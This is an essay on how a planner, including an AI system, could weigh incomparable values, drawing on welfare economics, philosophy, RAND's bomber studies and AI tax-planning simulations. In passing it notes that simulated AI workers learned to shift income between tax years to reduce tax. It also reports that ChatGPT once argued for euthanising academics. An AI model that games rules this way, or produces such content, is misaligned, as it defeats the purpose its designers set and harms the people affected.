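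Two governments have published values of e for official use. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, used 1.3, so a pound counts about 6 times as much to someone with a quarter of another person's income. After a 2025 review, the Treasury promised a simpler edition for early 2026. In the United States, the OMB's November 2023 revision of Circular A-4 allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income and recommended an e of 1.4. At that value, a dollar counts twice as much to a household on about 61 per cent of the median income as to one on the median, and about 7 times as much at $20,000 as at $80,000.

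In an executive order of 31 January 2025, President Trump told the OMB to revoke the 2023 circular, which contained the American weights, and restore the 2003 version. Under that version, agencies describe who gains and who loses but add up dollars without weighting them. Viscusi's complaint that such weights are arbitrary is a fair criticism of 1.4, but it applies equally to the 0 that replaced it. A stated weight is easy for the next government to find and delete, while an unweighted total rarely attracts the same attention.

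### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi tried to show that a planner has to add up utilities rather than combine them in some other way. His theorem concerns choices between lotteries (plans with uncertain results) and has three premises.

1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible results, with each result counted according to its probability.
2. The planner also ranks lotteries by the expected value of its own score.
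3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

It follows that the planner's score is a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant that never affects a choice:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Because the planner is indifferent whenever everyone else is, its score can depend only on people's utilities. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each person's utility for the gamble is halfway between their utilities for the outcomes, and the planner's score for the gamble is halfway between its scores for them. The planner's score must therefore be a weighted sum of people's utilities, because only a weighted sum always preserves halfway points in this way.

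Real planners and people satisfy such conditions only roughly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) offers some reassurance by proving that small departures from the third premise lead to a rule close to a weighted sum.

Prioritarianism can require a planner to forbid a gamble that everyone wants to take. Suppose that each person can have a well-being of 45 for certain or toss their own coin for 100 or 0. Everyone prefers the toss, which is worth 50 on average. A prioritarian planner that values well-being by its square root scores the toss at an average of 5 per person and the certain 45 at 6.7, so it forbids the toss. A utilitarian will call this paternalism. Adler accepts it because a planner with a large population knows that about half of the people who toss will end up at 0, and he thinks that how people end up matters more than what they were willing to risk.

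The theorem also leaves open the weights a₁ to aₙ, and *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that comparisons between people enter through these weights. Suppose the safety programme gives Ann a utility of 6 and Bo 2, while the investment gives Ann 3 and Bo 4. With equal weights, the safety programme has the higher total, 8 to 7. But utilities that represent a person's choices between lotteries have no natural unit. If the planner multiplies all of Bo's numbers by 10, they describe his choices just as well, but the investment now has the higher total, 43 to 26. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) likewise concludes that a general version of the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of the utilities already has a meaning of its own.

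One remedy is to also require impartiality, as *Measure of Morality* (2025) does. If two people swap utility levels and everything else stays the same, the planner's ranking must not change. This makes the weights equal, but it helps only if we already know that a 5 for Ann and a 5 for Bo describe equally good lives.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that these utilities do not measure how strongly people feel. Ann may refuse a gamble because losing would hurt her badly or because she dislikes gambling, and her choices look the same in both cases. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) also records Amartya Sen's strong opposition. According to the paper, one of Harsanyi's premises is much stronger than it looks. When his theorem and a parallel theorem about strength of preference both hold, the two kinds of utility have to coincide, so anyone who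 doubts that they do has a reason to doubt the premises.

### Robbins's objection

The British economist Lionel Robbins had argued in 1932 that nothing could supply the missing scale. Observers can see that Ann prefers tea to coffee and would give up two biscuits to get it, but not whether she enjoys the tea more than Bo does. Ann cannot tell either, because she knows only her own mind. In 1938 Robbins retold a story about an official in India who explained utilitarianism to a Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathise with the Brahmin, but he could find no scientific way to show that he was wrong.

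Kenneth Arrow took the same view in 1951, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts. The compensation test was partly an attempt to satisfy Robbins, since it requires only that winners could compensate losers. But the planner in the incinerator case still has to compare people, whether it treats the two towns' dollars as equal or weights them differently.

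Harsanyi replied that people make such comparisons constantly and often well. A parent decides which child needs the new coat more, and a doctor decides which patient is in greater pain. In his account, they do this by imagining that they have the other person's circumstances and tastes, and they rely on people being much alike. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that comparisons are meaningless, but a weaker one to the Brahmin, who denies that people are much alike and would say that the official had imagined wrongly.

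A planner can also work with less information about people's welfare. Manski points out that Rawls, the philosopher most closely associated with maximin, assumed only that people can be ranked from worse off to better off. Harsanyi also needed to know how much better off one person is than another. In the table, anyone who accepts that Ann is never better off than Bo or Cal can apply maximin without estimating the size of any gap. Sen later showed how allowing either kind of comparison gives a planner more rules to choose from. But a planner that knows only who is worse off cannot decide whether a large gain to Cal outweighs a small loss to Ann.

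The most convincing reply accepts Robbins's main point, that economics cannot prove that people have equal capacities for satisfaction. He was willing to assume this himself, and he did not think that policy could do without comparisons between people. Bergson's approach is consistent with this because it puts the comparison into the social welfare function as an ethical premise that anyone can read and reject. Whoever writes the function still has a great deal of power. Korinek and Balwit (2022) warn in *Aligned with Whom?* that an altruist who runs an AI system on a mistaken view of what society prefers becomes a dictator in effect. They would have AI systems follow social preferences only where there is general agreement. That would rule out many bad plans, but it would give no answer where people disagree, such as on how much output to give up for a more equal distribution.

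### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) presents a small planner that takes a social welfare function as its input. In their simulation, four AI workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns the least skilled worker 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. The workers learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, to maximise a utility that rises ever more slowly with coins and falls with labour.

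A second AI system, the planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets ten times in each run and shares the revenue equally among the workers. It can see what they earn and trade but not how skilled they are. The planner and the workers learn together, because high taxes change how much the workers do, and that changes which taxes are best.

The planner's main objective was

score = equality × productivity

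Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything. The AI planner scored 16 per cent higher than the best existing method, a tax formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001. Compared with no taxes, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and reduced productivity by 11 per cent. Under this objective, that gain in equality would have justified a fall in productivity of up to 32 per cent.

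Multiplying output by equality gives much more weight to poorer workers' coins. With four workers, the score is 2 times the poorest worker's coins, plus 4/3 times the next worker's, plus 2/3 times the third's. The richest worker's coins add nothing, because an extra coin for that worker raises output and lowers equality by amounts that exactly cancel. For Ann, Bo and Cal, plan A scores 54, plan B 99 and plan C 108, so plan C comes first, as it does under maximin. The formula also leaves out labour, so a plan that doubled everyone's working hours for one extra coin each would raise the score.

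In the 2022 journal version, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) also trained the planner on an objective that they called utilitarian. It was not the plain sum that the 2020 version had given that name. It averaged the workers' utilities after dividing each by the worker's income before tax, so a worker with a quarter of another's income got four times the weight, on top of the curve already built into utility. Against the Saez formula, the planner's gains were

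| Workers | "Utilitarian" objective | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | more than 8% | more than 12% |
| 10 | more than 2% | 8.6% |

The two objectives led to similar taxes with four workers but not with ten. With ten, the rates on incomes between 9 and 160 coins followed different patterns, and the planner taxed less overall when it maximised equality times productivity. The choice of objective also changed how the older systems ranked. The Saez formula always beat a version of the US federal income tax on the "utilitarian" measure but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

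Whether the AI planner improved on the Saez formula also depended on the measure when the 2020 team tested an AI tax schedule on people who earned real money online. The schedule did about as well as the formula on equality and productivity, and better on welfare weighted by inverse income. Zheng and colleagues said their conclusions were not meant for real-world use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's advantage also depends on the simulation including every way people can respond. The simulated workers learned to shift income from one tax year to another, but they could not hide it.

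### Planners since 2025

More recent systems use language models. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposed tax schedules for 100 simulated workers, whose occupations and incomes were drawn from US census data. The planner again maximised utilities divided by income. According to the abstract, it achieved higher welfare than Saez's approach, but the Saez-style schedules scored higher in the main comparisons. With seven tax brackets, welfare was 93 per cent higher under the language model's schedule than under actual US federal rates, and 114 per cent higher under the Saez-style schedule. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports a language-model planner that beat the Saez formula in its own simulation by raising equality without much loss of productivity.

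Percentages like 93 and 114 need careful interpretation because utility, unlike total coins, has no natural zero. Adding the same constant to every worker's utility would leave each worker's choices unchanged but could make the percentages much larger or smaller.

The definition of utility matters just as much. In *ADAGE* (2025), a learned tax policy raised social welfare well above the level without taxes, and the gain came from households working less. A planner that maximised equality times productivity would not have counted the extra leisure as a benefit. In one version of their simulation, Karten and colleagues deducted a penalty from the utility of any worker dissatisfied with the taxes. One simulated entrepreneur, earning about $180,000, was satisfied if he kept at least 65 cents of his next dollar and paid less than a quarter of his income in tax. The penalty was set so that a mismatch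 in a single bracket would halve a worker's utility. It therefore favoured tax cuts for people who resent paying, even if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

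## The view that some values cannot be put on a single scale

Both approaches described so far score each plan with a single number and rank plans from worst to best. This is true whether the planner adds up dollars or utilities, and however it weights them. Some philosophers and economists deny that everything worth planning for can be scored this way. They hold that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a common scale.

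The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes a mild claim from a strong one. The mild claim is that one thing may be clearly better than another although nobody can say by how much. This would often not matter to a planner, which needs only a ranking to find the best plan. It would matter for gambles, because a ranking cannot show whether an even chance of the best plan or the worst is preferable to the middle plan for certain. The strong claim is that for some pairs of options, neither is better and they are not equally good. Numerical scores cannot represent such pairs, because two scores are always either equal or one is higher.

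### Neurath's planning in kind

Otto Neurath, an Austrian economist and philosopher, wanted to plan a whole economy without any common unit. He studied war economies, in which governments plan directly for needs such as food and munitions instead of profit. During the First World War he headed a section on the subject for Austria's Ministry of War, and he thought a peacetime economy could work the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy*, he rejected money, labour and pleasure as units of account. A scale of pleasure would need a zero point and a fixed unit, and he saw no way to establish them even for one person, let alone several. He also doubted that pleasures could be added together.

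He proposed "calculation in kind" instead. Statisticians would record how people live: what they eat, how they are housed, how much they read and work, how often and how seriously they fall ill, how much time they spend walking, at worship or enjoying art. Each possible plan would have its own profile. Two invented ones, per person per year, might be

| | Plan D | Plan E |
|---|---|---|
| Living space | 30 m² | 24 m² |
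| Hours worked | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Days of illness | 9 | 7 |
| Books read | 6 | 10 |

People would directly judge which way of life they prefer. Someone who chooses plan E does not have to say how many square metres one day of illness is worth.

Neurath's example was a choice between production methods that use a lot of coal and those that use a lot of labour. In a 1928 passage quoted by Martinez-Alier et al. (1998), he wrote that the answer depends on what one expects from water power and solar heat, and on whether one fears that burning coal now will leave thousands to freeze later. He saw "no possibility of reducing the production plan to some kind of unit", and he called the ideal of settling such questions by calculation "pseudorationality". When reasons could not settle a choice, he preferred tossing a coin to relying on a bad theory.

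Ludwig von Mises, in *Human Action*, called calculation in kind worthless because nobody can add or subtract unlike things. Greenwood (2006), in *Commensurability and beyond*, points out that Mises accepted that people have values money cannot express. His objection was narrower: he thought planners needed a common unit for the means of production, such as steel and machine time. Kantorovich's method later met part of this objection. Given targets in kind, such as a number of flats and a number of clinics, it can calculate shadow prices for steel and machine time without a market, but it cannot choose the targets.

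The number of possible plans is a harder problem for Neurath. A computer could produce millions of feasible profiles, more than anyone could read. It could discard any profile that is worse than another in every row, but with twenty or thirty rows, few profiles can be ruled out this way. Some person or program has to draw up a shortlist, and will apply a standard of its own in doing so. Neurath later retreated a little. Around 1919 he was arguing for an economy with no money or markets, but in exile after the Nazi annexation of Austria he moved towards the weaker claim, much easier to defend, that monetary calculation is not enough for rational decisions about labour and goods.

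### Different ways of valuing

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers an explanation of why values might lack a common unit. She holds that to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it, and people value things in different ways. They use a tool, admire a painting and respect a stranger. She imagines someone who can save a dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She argues that people ordinarily think about such a choice by considering what they owe to the mother and to the friend, rather than which has the greater total value. Anderson thinks that a claim about which is worth more is neither true nor false when the comparison would serve no practical purpose.

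Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, replies that people do sometimes need the comparisons that Anderson considers pointless. A planner with one budget for hospices and parks is an obvious case. Anderson could answer that the planner can base its decision on what a society owes the dying, which does not require measuring a hospice against a park.

The philosopher Joseph Raz considered someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Many people would find the offer insulting. In Raz's view, refusing to trade companionship for money is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, since that would make everyone who gives up company for money irrational. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. If so, it gives a planner a reason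 to respect the convention, but it is weaker evidence about the values themselves.

In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argue against pricing life, health and nature in regulation, because these are not commodities and a dollar figure misdescribes them. They think the pay a worker accepts for a dangerous job is a poor guide to what a company may do to people who live downwind and have not agreed to any risk. They want officials to consider costs and benefits as a whole, without converting deaths into dollars. Standards could then be based on what protects health or on what the best available technology can achieve, as in much American environmental law of the 1970s.

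Banzhaf records a related worry about the value of a statistical life. A lax rule will kill particular people, even if nobody knows beforehand who they are. If people would accept, for example, a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for less than a thousandth of what they would want for certain death, a policy that values only risks may be biased against health. One critic asked in 1982 whether this amounted to "murdering statistical lives".

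### Rights that no total can outweigh

Suppose a planner could save five patients by killing one healthy person for organs. This raises L by four in the formula Y + wL, so a planner that puts any positive weight on life would favour it. Subtracting a penalty larger than 4w for each killing would block this plan, but the planner would still kill one person to prevent two other killings. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights are instead "side constraints", which forbid an agent to kill an innocent person even when doing so would reduce the number of killings.

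A planner could also rank one value above another without exception. The philosopher James Griffin called this "trumping". Even the smallest amount of the first value counts for more than any amount of the second. Trumping does not strictly require incommensurability, since both values might be measurable, but it becomes impractical when decisions involve risk. Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year and its planner gives each life a weight of $30 trillion, so that no gain smaller than a year's output could justify a death. A new road that adds a one-in-a-million chance of a single death must then produce $30 million in benefits to be worth building, and almost no project would keep passing such a test.

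Defenders of rights therefore have to say which risks violate a right. Deliberate killing does, and reckless pollution may, but ordinary traffic presumably does not. Where they set the boundary is a value judgement, even if they have good arguments for it, and the planner needs that judgement before it can start.

### The small-improvement argument

Neurath and Anderson mostly appeal to examples. Raz and Chang did much to develop a more formal argument that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Raz's example was a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. A planner might face such a choice between keeping a valley with an old village and flooding it for a dam that supplies cheap electricity.

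1. After careful thought, the valley is not better than the dam, and the dam is not better than the valley.
2. Engineers find a way to build the dam for $1 million less. The cheaper dam is better than the original dam.
3. The cheaper dam is still not better than the valley. A saving of $1 million does not settle a choice like this.
4. If the valley and the original dam were equally good, anything better than the dam would also be better than the valley. By step 3 the cheaper dam is not, so they were not equally good.
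5. The valley is therefore neither better than the original dam, nor worse, nor equally good.

This is a problem for a single-number objective. If neither the valley nor the dam has the higher score, both must score the same, say 100. The cheaper dam must then score more than 100, so the planner will flood the valley to save $1 million. Scoring the valley at 120 would prevent this, but it would contradict step 1.

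Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, applies this to machine learning, which trains systems to raise or lower one number. He concludes that such a system cannot resolve these choices, and that people should not want it to. The first conclusion does not apply to every possible planner, since a planner could use a range of weights instead of one. Suppose that any figure from $50 million to $150 million is a defensible value for the valley, and that the original dam is worth $100 million after costs. The dam is worth more than the valley at the bottom of the range and less at the top, so the planner reports that neither is better. Adding $1 million to the dam's value would not change this, but adding $60 million would make the dam better at every figure in the range, and the planner could then recommend it. Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking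 over the world*, considers the ideal to be an AI architecture that can represent such cases, though she thinks it would require serious collaboration between computer scientists and philosophers.

Gaps in the ranking also create a problem over time. If a planner may choose any option that is not worse than the alternative, it might keep the valley this year instead of building the dam. Next year it could replace the valley with a slightly worse dam than the one it rejected, and the year after it could drain that dam to get a slightly worse valley than the original. Each swap is allowed, but the planner ends up with something plainly worse than what it started with. John Broome, an economist turned philosopher, suggests that choosing the valley over the dam also means choosing it over any worse dam, so the planner should stick to its choice unless it disowns that choice. A machine could easily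 follow this rule by keeping a record of what it has rejected.

Risk adds another difficulty, which the philosopher Caspar Hare described in 2010. Suppose a planner must choose between two programmes when next year is equally likely to be wet or dry. Programme X would give an improved valley in a wet year and an improved dam in a dry one. Programme Y would give the ordinary dam in a wet year and the ordinary valley in a dry one. X seems better because it offers the same chances of a valley or a dam, and whichever results will be improved. But the improved valley is not better than the ordinary dam, and the improved dam is not better than the ordinary valley, so X is no better than Y in either kind of year. The planner has to decide which of these two arguments to trust.

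### Parity, vagueness or ignorance

Chang thinks that in these cases a fourth relation holds, which she calls parity. Two options are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. To show that the two are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, so if a small difference in creativity cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, he is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. *Parity and Comparability* objects that the assumption about small differences comes close to assuming the conclusion. Anyone who believes in incomparable pairs will expect comparability to end somewhere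 along the series.

Chang holds that if the valley and the dam are on a par, the planner's existing reasons don't settle the choice, but someone can still create a new reason by committing to either option. Goodman wants to keep such choices away from machines because he thinks only people can create reasons this way.

Other philosophers accept the example but reject the conclusion. Some, including Broome, explain the example by vagueness. "Bald" has borderline cases, and counting hairs does not resolve them. "Better" may be the same, in which case it is neither true nor false that the dam is better than the valley. A small improvement rarely moves a case out of the borderline area, just as one extra hair rarely settles whether a man is bald. Chang concedes that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with this explanation. She replies that once speakers stipulate a cut-off for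 baldness, they have nothing left to argue about, while a stipulation about the dam and the valley would leave open which is really better. That seems right about the valley, though a defender of vagueness could say it shows only that people care much more about valleys than about baldness.

A simpler explanation is that one option may be better but people cannot tell which. Chang answers with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet where only taste matters and the chooser has tried both. The chooser has all the relevant facts, but may find that neither tastes better and that adding whipped cream to the pie does not settle the choice. This is a good answer for desserts, where the chooser is the authority, but it is much weaker for a dam, because a planner will always be ignorant of much of what the dam will do and perhaps of how much a village matters.

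If the problem is ignorance, the planner can use a single best estimate of the valley's value, perhaps the middle of the range, but should keep looking for evidence. If the problem is vagueness or parity, more evidence may never narrow the range, and there is no special reason to use the middle of it. The small-improvement argument therefore shows that a planner which would flood the valley for $1 million is more precise than anyone's judgement about valleys, but it does not prove that a single objective is impossible.

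### RAND's bombers

Most economists first object to this view on practical grounds, saying that a value with no number gets treated as zero. A famous example comes from the history of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation originally funded by the US Air Force.

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike. A team under Edwin Paxson looked for the mix of bombs and bombers that would do the most damage with a fixed budget and a fixed supply of nuclear material. As Banzhaf recounts, the team used hundreds of equations to compare more than 400,000 configurations. In 1950 it recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys without nuclear weapons, to overwhelm the Soviet defences. The Air Force wanted its newer turbojets. Many of its senior officers had been pilots, and they were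 furious that the main objective gave no weight to the lives of the crews. They rejected the study.

The study had other faults besides the missing weight. The team allowed for only one strike, so surviving crews had no value even for later missions. It also assumed that bombers would fly from North America, although real plans used bases abroad for refuelling. Its models of air combat predicted that 60 per cent of planes would be shot down in an encounter, but wartime experience suggested 2 per cent.

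The main version of RAND's model left out crew deaths, although the team could estimate them. Three alternative versions each minimised one quantity per unit of damage: dollars spent, tons of aircraft lost or lives lost. The team had no rate at which to exchange lives for dollars, so none of these versions balanced the two. Minimising only deaths would have left out cost.

Jack Hirshleifer, a RAND economist, saw this within months. He reasoned that if the Air Force would give up $15,000 of equipment to save a man whose replacement would cost $10,000 to train, it should value each man lost at the most it would give up to save him. He admitted that "lives and dollars are incommensurable, but unfortunately the planners must compare them".

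His colleagues tried to avoid the comparison by showing the Air Force a frontier, the set of plans that no other plan beats on both cost and deaths.

| Fleet | Cost | Crew lost |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller | $1.0 billion | 2,000 |
| Mixed | $1.1 billion | 1,000 |
| Jet | $1.4 billion | 500 |

A fleet that cost $1.2 billion and lost 1,500 crew would not appear, because the mixed fleet is cheaper and safer, and nobody needs to put a price on a life to see that. This is close to what Neurath wanted. It would have been enough to prevent the 1950 mistake, because the generals would have seen 2,000 deaths in the first row.

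But choosing a fleet from the table implies a price for a life. The mixed fleet costs $100 million more than the propeller fleet and saves 1,000 people, so choosing it implies that a life is worth at least $100,000. Turning down the jets, which would save another 500 people for $300 million, implies that a life is worth at most $600,000. Armen Alchian, Charles Hitch, Hirshleifer and three colleagues pointed this out in 1951, and hoped that designers could learn early the rate at which the Air Force would trade money for lives and build it in. Hitch was more cautious in 1960, when he and Roland McKean wrote that no existing method gave a generally valid value of human life, and recommended showing the trade-offs.

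Carlson's 1963 dissertation carried out the more ambitious programme, but its results support the cautious one. Besides the bomber's ejection capsule, he studied the official instructions on when pilots whose flight controls had failed should eject and when they should attempt a landing. Following these instructions meant losing more aircraft in order to save some of the pilots. This implied that a pilot's life was worth at least $270,000, while the capsule implied at least $1.17 million. The figures do not conflict, since both are minimums. However, Carlson suspected that the capsule figure also reflected the commanders' sympathy for fellow pilots and their wish to show crews that the service valued them. An implied value can include such motives, so it is a poor guide to how much a life should count in the next decision.

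### The Environmental Protection Agency in 2026

Unlike the RAND analysts, who left out a weight they did not have, the Environmental Protection Agency dropped one it had used for decades. In January 2026 it stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects of fine particles and ozone. It made the change in its analysis for a new rule on emissions from gas turbines, mostly in power plants. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the same language would appear in all proposals from the agency's air office, including the coming repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants.

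The agency's stated reason was that its earlier analyses had often given specific dollar figures without ranges or other qualifications, creating a "false sense of precision" that made the science look more certain than it was. It also said the effects had become harder to estimate as pollution fell. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* reports that the agency promised to keep quantifying emissions until it was confident enough in its models to price the effects properly, but set no deadline. According to ABC News (2026), the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote that it would still consider lives saved when setting limits.

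Parts of this resemble Neurath's complaint about pseudorationality, but Ackerman and Heinzerling's alternative to pricing deaths was to list them alongside costs. The agency kept compliance costs in dollars and pollution in tons. Hubbell and Krupnick, in their report for Resources for the Future, complain that the turbine analysis neither priced nor quantified the health benefits. A reader who sees only the cost in dollars and the tons of nitrogen oxides can't tell whether the rule saves three people or three hundred, whereas RAND's frontier included a column for deaths.

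Critics mainly answer the argument from uncertainty by saying that uncertain benefits should be given as a range. Viscusi called the agency's use of a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented", and said that the air rules in question account for a dominant share of the mortality benefits of its recent regulations. The agency denies using a zero value, but his description is reasonable because leaving a benefit blank has the same effect on the total as entering zero. If the deaths a rule would prevent could plausibly be valued at anything from $1 billion to $10 billion, zero is well outside that range.

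It is harder to say how much difference leaving benefits unpriced has made. The final turbine rule is much less strict than the one the Biden administration proposed, and for some gas plants it weakens protections that had stood for twenty years. But the new administration wanted looser rules in any case, so the policy may have shaped the accounting. Legal limits on the practice seem weak. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under George W. Bush, said the agency must consider both costs and benefits but no enforceable rule prescribes how, in remarks reproduced by his law firm, Bracewell (2026). Another law firm, Arnold & Porter (2026), says the pause in pricing will last while the agency considers alternative techniques.

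The two cases support the objection only in part. A value without a number is easily lost when everything around it has one and a formula or an official uses only the total. Reporting the value in its own units, and requiring someone to look at it before deciding, can prevent this. An AI planner that chooses among millions of plans without showing them to anyone lacks that safeguard, so for such a planner the objection is close to decisive.

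### Whether a limit is a price in disguise

In linear problems like Kantorovich's, a constraint that protects a value also implies a weight for it, even if the planner never assigns one. The best plan under the constraint is also among the best plans for some weighted sum, with the shadow price as the weight. For example, the earlier rule to prevent at least seven of ten deaths had a shadow price of $6 million. A planner with no such rule but a weight of exactly $6 million on each death could have chosen the same plan.

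The two planners make different choices when circumstances change. Suppose one has a weight of $7 million per death prevented and the other has the rule. The investment that competes with the safety programme may turn out to be more or less profitable, which changes how much output must be given up to prevent each death. The planners then prevent the following numbers of deaths.

| Output given up per death prevented | Weight of $7 million | Rule of at least seven |
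|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 | 7 |
| $6 million | 10 | 7 |
| $12 million | 0 | 7 |

A weight fixes the price of a life and lets the number of people saved vary, while a limit does the opposite. Someone who thinks that seven people have a right to protection will see the result in the bottom row as the purpose of the rule. The implied price doubles from the middle row to the bottom row although nobody's view of what a life is worth has changed, so the price is hard to interpret as a measure of that view.

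Defenders of limits also don't need to put a price on lives to move money to the programmes that save the most people for a given sum. Even Neurath could accept this, because it only compares lives with lives. But they do need to check which limits are necessary. The bombing study fixed the supply of nuclear material, which left its model with plenty of money and nothing to spend it on except decoys for the Soviets to shoot down. Hirshleifer's other criticism of the study was that the Air Force could have bought more nuclear material over several years.

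The rule does worst in the top row, where saving a life costs only $1 million. The rule-follower saves seven people and lets three die to keep $3 million of output, because saving more than seven doesn't count for anything under the rule. The obvious repair is to prevent at least seven deaths and then keep going as long as preventing each additional death costs less than a set amount. If that amount is $7 million, the planner prevents ten deaths in the first two rows and seven in the third, which is better than either planner in the table did. But the $7 million is a weight on a life, and the planner needs it to decide whether to save anyone beyond the first seven.

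## The view that markets, not a planner, should settle the values

Whether a planner follows willingness to pay, maximises welfare or respects limits, somebody must still choose a weight or a limit that applies to everyone. Friedrich Hayek thought nobody should have that power over a whole economy. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that people can live together without agreeing on what matters most, as long as nobody tries to run the economy by a single plan.

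### A complete ranking of ends

Hayek argued that the goals planners usually state, such as the common good or the general welfare, are too vague to settle any particular choice. If steel can go into tractors or hospital beds, the planner has to know which matters more, and the same is true of every other pair of competing uses. A single plan therefore requires what he called a "complete ethical code", in which every need of every person has its rank.

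No society has a shared code that ranks everyone's ends. People choose between their own ends without having to agree on whether one family's piano matters more than another's holiday. Hayek thought that shared morality had shrunk as civilisation grew, from rituals that governed almost every act to a few general limits within which people do as they like. Once the state controls all the resources, someone has to decide between the piano and the holiday, and most people will either have no opinion or disagree.

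Hayek doubted that voting could produce the ranking. Suppose three members of a parliament each favour a different plan, one built around housing, one around defence and one around farming. Each prefers their own plan to having none, but prefers having none to either of the others. All three want a plan, but each plan would lose two to one in a vote against having none. Voting on the parts separately can also fail. Suppose one member wants a steelworks and a coal mine to supply it, another wants a steelworks that runs on imported coal, and the third wants none of these. The steelworks passes two to one, but the mine and the imports each lose two to one, so the country gets a steelworks with no coal.

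Hayek expected parliaments to hand the job of planning to experts. A general can take on such a job because he has one aim, to win. Economic planners have to choose between ends, and since only they know which ends conflict, they will impose their own ranking. Parliament can accept or reject the finished plan but cannot steer it, and Hayek concluded that planning leads to dictatorship.

That prediction is the weakest part of the argument. Hayek cited an official estimate that German public authorities controlled the use of 53 per cent of national income in 1928, and thought that they therefore indirectly controlled almost all of economic life. Several European states have since spent about half of national income for decades and remained democracies. They are not a full test of a single plan, because much of that money goes on pensions and benefits, which people spend as they please. But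 their parliaments do weigh spending on hospitals against spending on roads every year without an agreed ranking of values. The rest of the argument does not depend on the prediction, because a budget that passes with 51 per cent of the vote still imposes a ranking on the other 49 per cent.

### Unknown wants and conflicting wants

Hayek's better-known argument, which he brought to the calculation debate and set out in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", is that the facts a planner needs are scattered among many people. An AI system that somehow collected all those facts would overcome that objection but not his 1944 objection, because a complete record of people's conflicting wants would not show who should give way.

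Hayek wrote in 1944 that no mind could take in the needs of all people and attach a weight to each. Perhaps a machine could, but it would have to adopt somebody's scale of values or make up a new one, because, as Hayek added, such scales exist only in individual minds. Megger (2025), in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, follows the economist James Buchanan in doubting that even individuals have well-defined objectives before they have to choose. If they are right, a planner would be filling gaps in people's preferences as well as ranking them.

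### Programmers, politicians and proof

Hanley applies both of Hayek's arguments to AI in his essay for AIER. He makes three claims about values, which need different kinds of support.

He says that programmers would bring their own values to the work, sometimes as open ideology and sometimes as unstated intuitions about hard moral questions. The same is true of anyone who sets the weight given to a human life, but a legislature could vote on that weight instead of leaving it to programmers. Programmers would still make less visible choices, such as whether to count deaths or life-years.

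He also predicts that politicians would press for changes. If Congress created a department to build the planning system, some members would want to influence the cost assigned to a ton of carbon dioxide, or to give extra weight to industries they consider vital to national security. Others would want to protect donors or employers in their districts. His main evidence is the American tariff on imported steel. Members from steel districts are a minority, but they can trade votes with colleagues who want other favours. He expects no better from a dictatorship, where managers of state firms would look for patrons who could get them more resources. The American distributional weights, which one administration introduced in 2023 and the next withdrew in 2025, fit his prediction.

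However, both cases come from a market economy. They show that politicians interfere with prices and official formulas, but not that planning would make this worse. Planning might, because changing one weight in a national planner would affect every industry at once. Hanley also reports that ChatGPT once gave him an argument for euthanising academics and refused a few days later, which he takes to mean that its makers had changed it. They may have, but such programs can also give different answers to the same question by chance.

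His remaining claim is that nobody can show any answer to be objectively correct. His evidence is that philosophers and economists still disagree, which is weak evidence because experts also disagree about questions that have answers. His other claims do not depend on this one. Even if someone proved that the right weight on a life was $9 million, steel producers would still want their tariff. If no proof is possible, that does not mean markets should settle the matter, because nobody can prove that the values behind market outcomes are correct either.

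### Trading without agreement

In a market, people with different ends need to agree only on a price. Suppose a church wants oak for its pews and a distillery wants it for whisky casks. Each may disapprove of what the other does, but the timber merchant sells to both. If oak becomes scarce, its price rises, so the distillery reuses old casks and the church makes part of each pew from pine. They have divided the oak without anyone deciding whether worship matters more than whisky.

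Hayek thought all people should have the final say over their own ends within a defined sphere. He did not assume that those ends are selfish, and the congregation may be buying pews for others. People can still act together where they agree, and he thought they agree most easily on things that serve many purposes, such as a road that takes worshippers to church and casks to the port.

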